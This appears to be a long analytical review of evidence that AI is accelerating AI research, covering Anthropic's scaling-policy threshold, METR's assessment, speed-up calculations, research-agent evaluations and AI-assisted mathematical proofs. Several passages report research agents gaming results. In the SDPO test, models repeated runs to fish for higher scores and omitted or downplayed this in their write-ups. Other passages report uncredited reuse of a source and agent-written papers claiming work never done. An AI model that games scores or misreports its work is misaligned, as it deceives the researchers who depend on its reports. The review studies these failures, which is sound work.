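*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may instead have come from the kind of training that helped OpenAI a year earlier. In 2024 the best scores on the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast, almost entirely because of OpenAI, which had started to train "reasoning" models by trial and error to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast, so each company has sped up once, by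 a similar amount. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents in 2024 were too weak.

This would explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then. We can't tell from the public scores which explanation is right, since OpenAI's faster trend also continued for a long time after 2024. METR had seen Anthropic's internal records on this kind of training when it settled on 80%, which is a reason to give its view more weight, but the records are not public.

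### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). It includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes, or expects, that its models' capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

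In April 2026, Anthropic said that the speed-up from AI was "well short of" a doubling. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

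METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

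In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote on 6 November that the company appeared to have crossed it already. On 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but called this uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

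Anthropic now accepts that it has met its own threshold. The remaining dispute is whether AI had already doubled the pace of progress and, if so, since when. METR's result does not fully settle this, because it compares recent progress with Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic was unusually slow in METR's comparison period, progress could be twice as fast as in that period without meeting the policy's test. The answer also depends on how much of the speed-up came from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

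### Cotra's calculation of the labour speed-up

Research needs compute as well as labour, so AI must have sped up researchers more than it sped up overall progress. Cotra uses three steps to estimate how much more.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and a "compute multiplier", which measures how much algorithmic improvements increase the effect of that compute. METR found that training compute was not growing faster than before, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. Suppose that algorithms and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. For total progress to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If compute contributed only a third of earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.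 Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

For the second step, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally and combine in a simple way, known as a Cobb-Douglas function:

algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If AI speeds up only the labour, doubling the pace requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Her figure of 4 to 9 comes from these two multiples.

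The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, which growth in staff and compute used to offset. When progress is twice as fast, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, but the company still adds staff and compute at about the old rate. The speed-up from AI therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Because Anthropic has been progressing faster for several months, Cotra thinks the labour speed-up may now be about tenfold, though she says it could easily be much more or much less.

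A tenfold speed-up in this sense means that researchers think, read, write and do everything else as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls in October, in which they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

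The first range, 4 to 9, depends heavily on how labour and experiments combine. The table keeps the rest of the calculation the same and changes only that assumption:

| How labour and experiments combine | Labour speed-up for twofold algorithmic progress | For threefold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Labour has a weight of one-third | 8 | 27 |
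| Equal weights, elasticity of substitution 0.7 | 5.4 | 26 |

Greenblatt suggested the weight of 0.55. One-third is roughly labour's share of OpenAI's research spending, and 0.7 is the elasticity from American manufacturing that sceptics use. A 27-fold speed-up is hard to believe, so anyone who thinks experiments matter that much has reason to doubt that AI doubled the pace.

The size of the overall acceleration matters just as much. If AI made Anthropic's progress only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps would imply a labour speed-up of about 2.6 to 3.2.

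Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson, who also worked on the growth models, is more cautious in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He takes METR's finding as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. A twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments stops progress almost immediately, but the shortage could still limit progress at five or ten times the old pace.

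### Why lines of code mislead

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold increase in code would imply for research. He stresses that this is his own view and that some colleagues disagree. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, a researcher's total output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

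The estimated productivity gain depends surprisingly little on how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would have moved most of their time to other tasks, so they would have to code 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code. The time this freed would still make them about 2.75 times as productive overall. If code is a very good substitute, with an elasticity of 3, they would spend nearly all their time on it and would need to code only about four times faster. Their total output would be about three times as high.

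The weakest assumption is that new code is as valuable as old code. In a METR experiment in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as it used to be, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also corrects for AI helping more with unimportant code, and the two corrections together reduce researchers' speed-up to about 2.

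AI also makes it practical to do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labour, because it would probably not have paid someone to work on them for that long.

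Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive by mid-2026, far below Cotra's tenfold figure for October. Some of the difference may be real, because the models improved in between and AI also helps with work other than coding. If the overall acceleration was smaller than METR estimated, that would also explain much of the difference.

### Why self-reports and task success mislead

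In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold gain in output from AI on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a much stronger claim that readmight take from this, that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, a gain of that size is very unlikely.

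People also tend to confuse speed with value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Even the value estimate may be too high. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. That result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

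Companies can use weak surveys to argue for either fast or slow progress. In its February risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) found the survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this mainly on other evidence.

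OpenAI relies more on records of what its agents do. In September 2026, it said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did three days' work for every day worked by a human researcher. OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as these measures suggest.

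In November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

How much time a researcher saves by delegating tasks to AI depends on the success rate and on how long it takes to check the results and redo the failures. Suppose a researcher delegates 100 tasks that would take three hours each, spends half an hour checking every result, and redoes the failures by hand. At a success rate of 23%, the work takes 281 hours instead of 300, a saving of only 6%. At 46%, it takes 212 hours, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Quicker checking or useful partial results would increase the speed-up, while an undetected error could cancel it.

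Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they delegate only the work that agents do well, the success rate can rise without agents getting any better. If they give agents harder work as they improve, the rate can stay flat despite large improvements. Testing every model on the same tasks avoids this problem, but those tasks are less like real research.

### What outside access would settle

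Much of the disagreement is about facts that Anthropic already has. Its records could show whether the faster progress came from a few big advances in training, as nostalgebraist suggests, or from a steady rise in the number of useful discoveries. Kwa would like to know how researchers divided their time before they had agents and how they divide it now, because this would show how well extra code substitutes for other work. Comparing the quality of a sample of old and new code would help correct the eightfold figure.

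Anthropic could have METR's work checked without publishing its trade secrets by letting a second outside team read the full evidence under the same confidentiality rules and make its own estimate of AI's share. If that team also arrived at about 80%, the public would no longer depend on METR's judgement alone. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, has acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the unredacted report and supports a proposal to subpoena the company.

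The same assessment would be especially useful at OpenAI, because its researchers also rely heavily on agents and its gains from reasoning training came earlier. If agents are now the main cause of faster progress, OpenAI's progress should have sped up a second time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he supports giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.

Records of past work can't fully separate AI's effect from that of other changes at the same time, but an experiment could do so more directly. A company could randomly assign some teams to use only year-old models for two months, then have people who don't know the assignments judge the results. METR could not run a similar trial with outside developers because they were unwilling to work without AI. A company could require its own staff to take part, but it would have to accept slower progress while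 its competitors carried on.

More access would help less in showing whether Anthropic's models are improving as fast at messy, open-ended work. The company's benchmarks mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and its models solve a growing share of them. METR has the same difficulty with its tests of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

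## Tests of AI systems doing research on their own

Company records mix the work of AI with the work of the people who direct it. To measure what a model can do alone, researchers give it a fixed task and compare the result with a known standard. Models now match or beat skilled people on many tasks where someone else sets the goal and a computer can score the result. They do much worse when they have to invent something or judge whether their own results are good enough.

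### Carrying out experiments

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same test. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without introducing errors. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

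Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't show that real training could be made 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative. A person with a whole week might also do much better than the human figure of 4 times.

Since developers no longer want to work without AI, METR can't easily repeat its 2025 trial comparing people with and without it. In a November 2026 pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR therefore gave everyone AI and varied the model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The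 pilot covers one task and measures only the gain from one model to another, but METR can repeat it whenever a new model comes out.

Anthropic had AI agents design their own experiments on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score is 0% if the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it does as well as it would when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

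Two people working ordinary weeks put in about 80 hours, and the agents had roughly ten times that. The extra time is a real advantage of AI, because agents are cheap to run. However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Agents that make enough attempts to raise one fixed score may find a method that suits the test better than the underlying problem.

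### Inventing a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested invention using a recent discovery that the models had never read about. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips, without internet access, to find a new technique that beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their gains with SDPO's.

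Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown and excluding gains that came from breaking the terms of the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

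The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but neither fully solved the task. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but stopped after several experiments went badly. Even a good method can look useless until the details are right, so a researcher who has the right idea still has to judge how long to keep trying.

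SDPO is a demanding standard because Epoch AI chose it after it had worked. Many human researchers with the same budget would presumably also have failed to find anything as good. The models' failure to match this one successful paper therefore doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a broader test that does not depend on a single score. For each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, they gave an agent the paper's central question, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, further credits for experiments and full internet access.

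The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, so a lack of ideas was not the main problem. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

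Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, were already known for doubting that AI would transform research quickly. The study also had no human comparison. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and a good doctoral student might also fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days. The time limit does less to explain the unspent budget, because an agent that stops early would not benefit from more time.

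AI agents also often misreport their work outside AI research. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, on questions supplied by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions. About five in six (114) failed an integrity check, so someone has to check every paper. Most often, the failed papers claimed work that the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

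### Choosing the next experiment

Poor research can result from bad choices or from bad programming, and most tests don't separate the two causes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them by having the tested model describe an experiment in words, while a second AI system, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results. The tested model then interprets the results and designs the next experiment. It gets up to 40 hours of computing on one chip for each of eight tasks, which include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

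For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many from leading AI companies, and paid them to read up on the field first. The experts worked with the same programming agent and budget, but could not use AI to plan experiments. The standard for each task was the best human attempt.

The tests measure success by how much compute a model saves compared with an expert. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be small or very large. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

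This result matters for the growth models, in which a shortage of compute for experiments can stop the loop from sustaining itself. A system that learns twice as much from each hour of computing partly makes up for the shortage. As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model. The model's estimate of the chance that better research judgement alone would produce runaway growth rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These figures assume that the three-month doubling continues and that the eight tasks represent frontier research.

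In the same runs, the models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Final scores can grow more slowly than the multiplier when late progress on a task is slow. Suppose an expert gains 5 points each time the compute doubles and finishes on 100. A model that is always 5 points ahead reaches 100 with half the compute and finishes on 105. A model that is always 10 points ahead needs only a quarter of the compute and finishes on 110. The multiplier has doubled from 2 to 4, but the final score has risen by only 5 points. So the models now need much less compute to match expert results, but the margin by which they finally exceed those results has not grown much.

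TasteVal also supplies the problem and gives quick feedback, which real research often does not. Anthropic has tested models on decisions its own researchers faced. In research sessions from January to March 2026, it found 129 moments where a researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It showed Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

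The researchers' choices in these cases were unusually easy to beat because the researcher had gone wrong every time. Anthropic also tried 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been a strong one, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose every decision were one of these two kinds and Mythos Preview won 20% of the second kind. It would make better choices than the researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions were detours. Skilled researchers probably take detours less often than that. A model could still be useful as a second opinion if people could tell which of its suggestions to accept.

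*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge which research projects are worth doing. Models chose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and their choices were compared with the preferences of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, chance could move such a score by about ten points in either direction. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so agreement doesn't show that a choice was right.

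A test in political science found a similar difference between planning a study and choosing its question. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a prominent political scientist. The models planned studies better than he did, but their research questions were usually no better than his.

### The time-horizon trend

Many forecasts of automated research rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. According to Anthropic, this length used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. If that pace continues, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a skilled person weeks.

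METR's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons are much less certain. If METR's estimates of human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

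Equal multiples on the chart also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude's horizon rose from four minutes to an hour and a half in the year to March 2025, and much of that rise was in the easier range below 30 minutes. The later rise to 12 hours was a smaller multiple but may have needed a larger gain in ability.

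Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more basic objection, that the tasks are too unlike real work. He compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of tasks that AI completes inside companies, at a success rate of 80%. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this difference may come from staff giving agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the company figures down. But the difference is large enough that forecasts shouldn't treat a one-month time horizon as the ability to do any month-long research project.

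### Why the newest models are hard to measure

METR's tasks have also become too short. Most of the tasks it used for its original estimates took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and most of the results stayed within the old margins of error. But when it later tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

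The capability update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the tests useful, but METR rated designs by newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas designs a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

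Longer tasks are expensive because METR has to pay skilled people for days or weeks to find out how long each one takes. Open-ended tasks need experts to grade every answer, and those experts may disagree. Researchers can therefore afford only a few of the most informative tasks, which makes trends hard to see. Matt Putz of METR expects this to remain a problem for work that is hard to check.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded that it was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it did well at training a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could edit the text of the evaluation, though METR approved the final version.

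Models with excellent benchmark scores have also fallen short on ordinary work. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

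### What researchers and forecasters expected

Before most of these tests, AI researchers commonly expected programming ability to lead to research ability. In the 25 interviews from 2025, seventeen people described a similar path (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). AI would first help with programming, then handle parts of research while people set the overall direction and checked the work, and finally run complete research projects by itself. One company researcher said that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D", meaning machine-learning research.

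The tests from 2026 suggest that the last step is larger than "almost" implies. Agents did all the engineering for the two NeurIPS questions, but the research still fell well short. Interviewees expected people to keep direction and oversight longest. One professor predicted that people would then become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies were. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample may overrepresent those with strong views.

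Forecasters have considered which test results should change their minds. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. At that speed, two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

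They then imagined that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI succeeding at day-long, automatically scored research tasks, because many already expected this by 2027. One participant said such tasks leave out novelty and open-ended planning. The study was a small pilot conducted before AI did much of the research at leading companies, but its forecasters were right to expect that success on short tasks would not settle the main question.

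### Whether judgement is a lasting limit

Anthropic argues that research judgement may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, like explaining why a joke is funny. The improvement in choosing experiments supports this view. Some of the evidence against it is also dated, since Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI got their worst results from models that already have successors.

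One reason to expect slower progress is that developers train models by trial and error most easily when a computer can check the answer quickly. A computer can check whether code runs faster, but it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was good. Epoch AI warns that the faster progress since reasoning models appeared may not extend to work that is hard to check. TasteVal doesn't show whether it will, because it tests judgement where feedback is quick.

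Judgement therefore looks like a current limit that may outlast the others, but there is no good evidence that it is permanent. It could also matter less than it seems, because agents that run enough experiments that need little compute can make up for some bad choices, as they did in Anthropic's supervision test. They can't do this when each experiment needs a large training run, or when they misjudge what a result means.

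A better test would extend the shadow evaluations to dozens of unpublished questions and give agents a month for each. Human researchers new to the questions would get the same time and compute, and graders would not know who had done the work. In some trials, the agents and the people would choose their own questions. After a year, the organisers could check which results other researchers had reproduced and used. If agents matched people on both the chosen and the assigned questions, it would be hard to argue that judgement was holding back automated research. If several new generations of models kept getting better at the engineering but not at the rest of research, the case for a lasting limit would be much stronger.

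## How far the speed-up carries over to science and medicine

Faster AI research speeds up other technology only if the abilities that improve AI are useful elsewhere. In 2026 AI transformed research mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It has changed medicine much less, because most of the time it takes to develop a drug is spent testing it on people.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

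Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into the self-improvement loop, so the loop can accelerate even if AI becomes hardly any more useful to a chemist.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each gain in algorithmic efficiency reaches them. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up the discovery of further improvements by 1.2%. Efficiency then grows faster and faster, because 1.2 is greater than 1. Suppose the same 1% rise also weakens the effect of later gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%. In the model, broad capabilities accelerate only if the difference between the two figures exceeds 1. Here it is 0.9, so their growth slows while AI keeps getting better at improving AI.

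The speed-up could weaken in practical fields because they lack data. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, but they call a clean division between such tasks and practical fields a strong simplification. A narrow speed-up would probably include much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, and it might eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

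Quick, automatic checking helps AI after training as well as during it, because a user can ask a model for many answers and keep the ones that pass. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten is still valuable if finding the correct answer takes almost no time or money.

### Which discoveries have sped up

METR looked for signs of acceleration in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), which compares the recent pace of public discoveries in several fields with their history. AI agents gathered the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse a program:

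| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's disclosures credited AI, so the cause of that rise is less certain. Serious flaws also increased less than minor ones. Attackers and defenders can both look for flaws, and either can usually test one immediately by trying to exploit it.

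METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, though this was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. But a paper can be trivial, so METR also examined lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up beforehand. AI had helped solve three of these problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which a mathematician and Claude found a counterexample. METR called this weak evidence because so few of the listed problems are solved in any year.

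The seven long-running optimisation efforts that METR followed showed no clear acceleration. One was the chess program Stockfish, which has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and continued at that pace. Another was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. AI had made five credited contributions to the contest, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

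This is surprising, because a stopwatch can score an optimisation as reliably as a proof checker can score a proof. METR suggests that people may have spent far more money on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it to optimise code, or that AI companies may be keeping their optimisations secret. The record-holders may also have left fewer improvements to find. Anthropic's models made its test code 52 times as fast, but nobody had spent years improving that code, whereas people were refining Stockfish long before language models could help. Even when results are easy to check, rapid progress therefore requires undiscovered improvements within reach and somebody willing to pay for the search.

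### The proofs of autumn 2026

METR's cautious finding on mathematics soon became outdated. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the results, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

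The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on only about 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took as much compute as three hours of using the most expensive version of ChatGPT. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that compute at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each problem with a result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, including the failures. Employing a mathematician for a few weeks could cost more.

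Some of the solutions applied methods from one part of mathematics to a distant part. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in two of them, for problems that "could not be farther apart". A system trained on nearly everything written can try a method in fields that the method's inventor never studied. These solutions are good evidence that AI's ability is general within mathematics.

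One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number, and how far the estimate can be wrong depends on where the zeta function equals zero. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, that none lies beyond a certain distance from the line. This limits the error for the primes below a number x to roughly x^(7/8), compared with roughly √x if Riemann was right. For the primes below 10^16, these limits are 100 trillion and 100 million, leaving aside smaller factors.

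On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas OpenAI used single prompts (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

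The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, too many for any referee to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after confirming that the formal statement expressed Riemann's hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement and that the proof was valid. Several checking programs, written independently in different programming languages, accepted the proof. One of them checked all of it in 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

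AI is also making such checks much easier to prepare. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer can verify. By November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. The company Axiom Math found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while translating another enormous proof.

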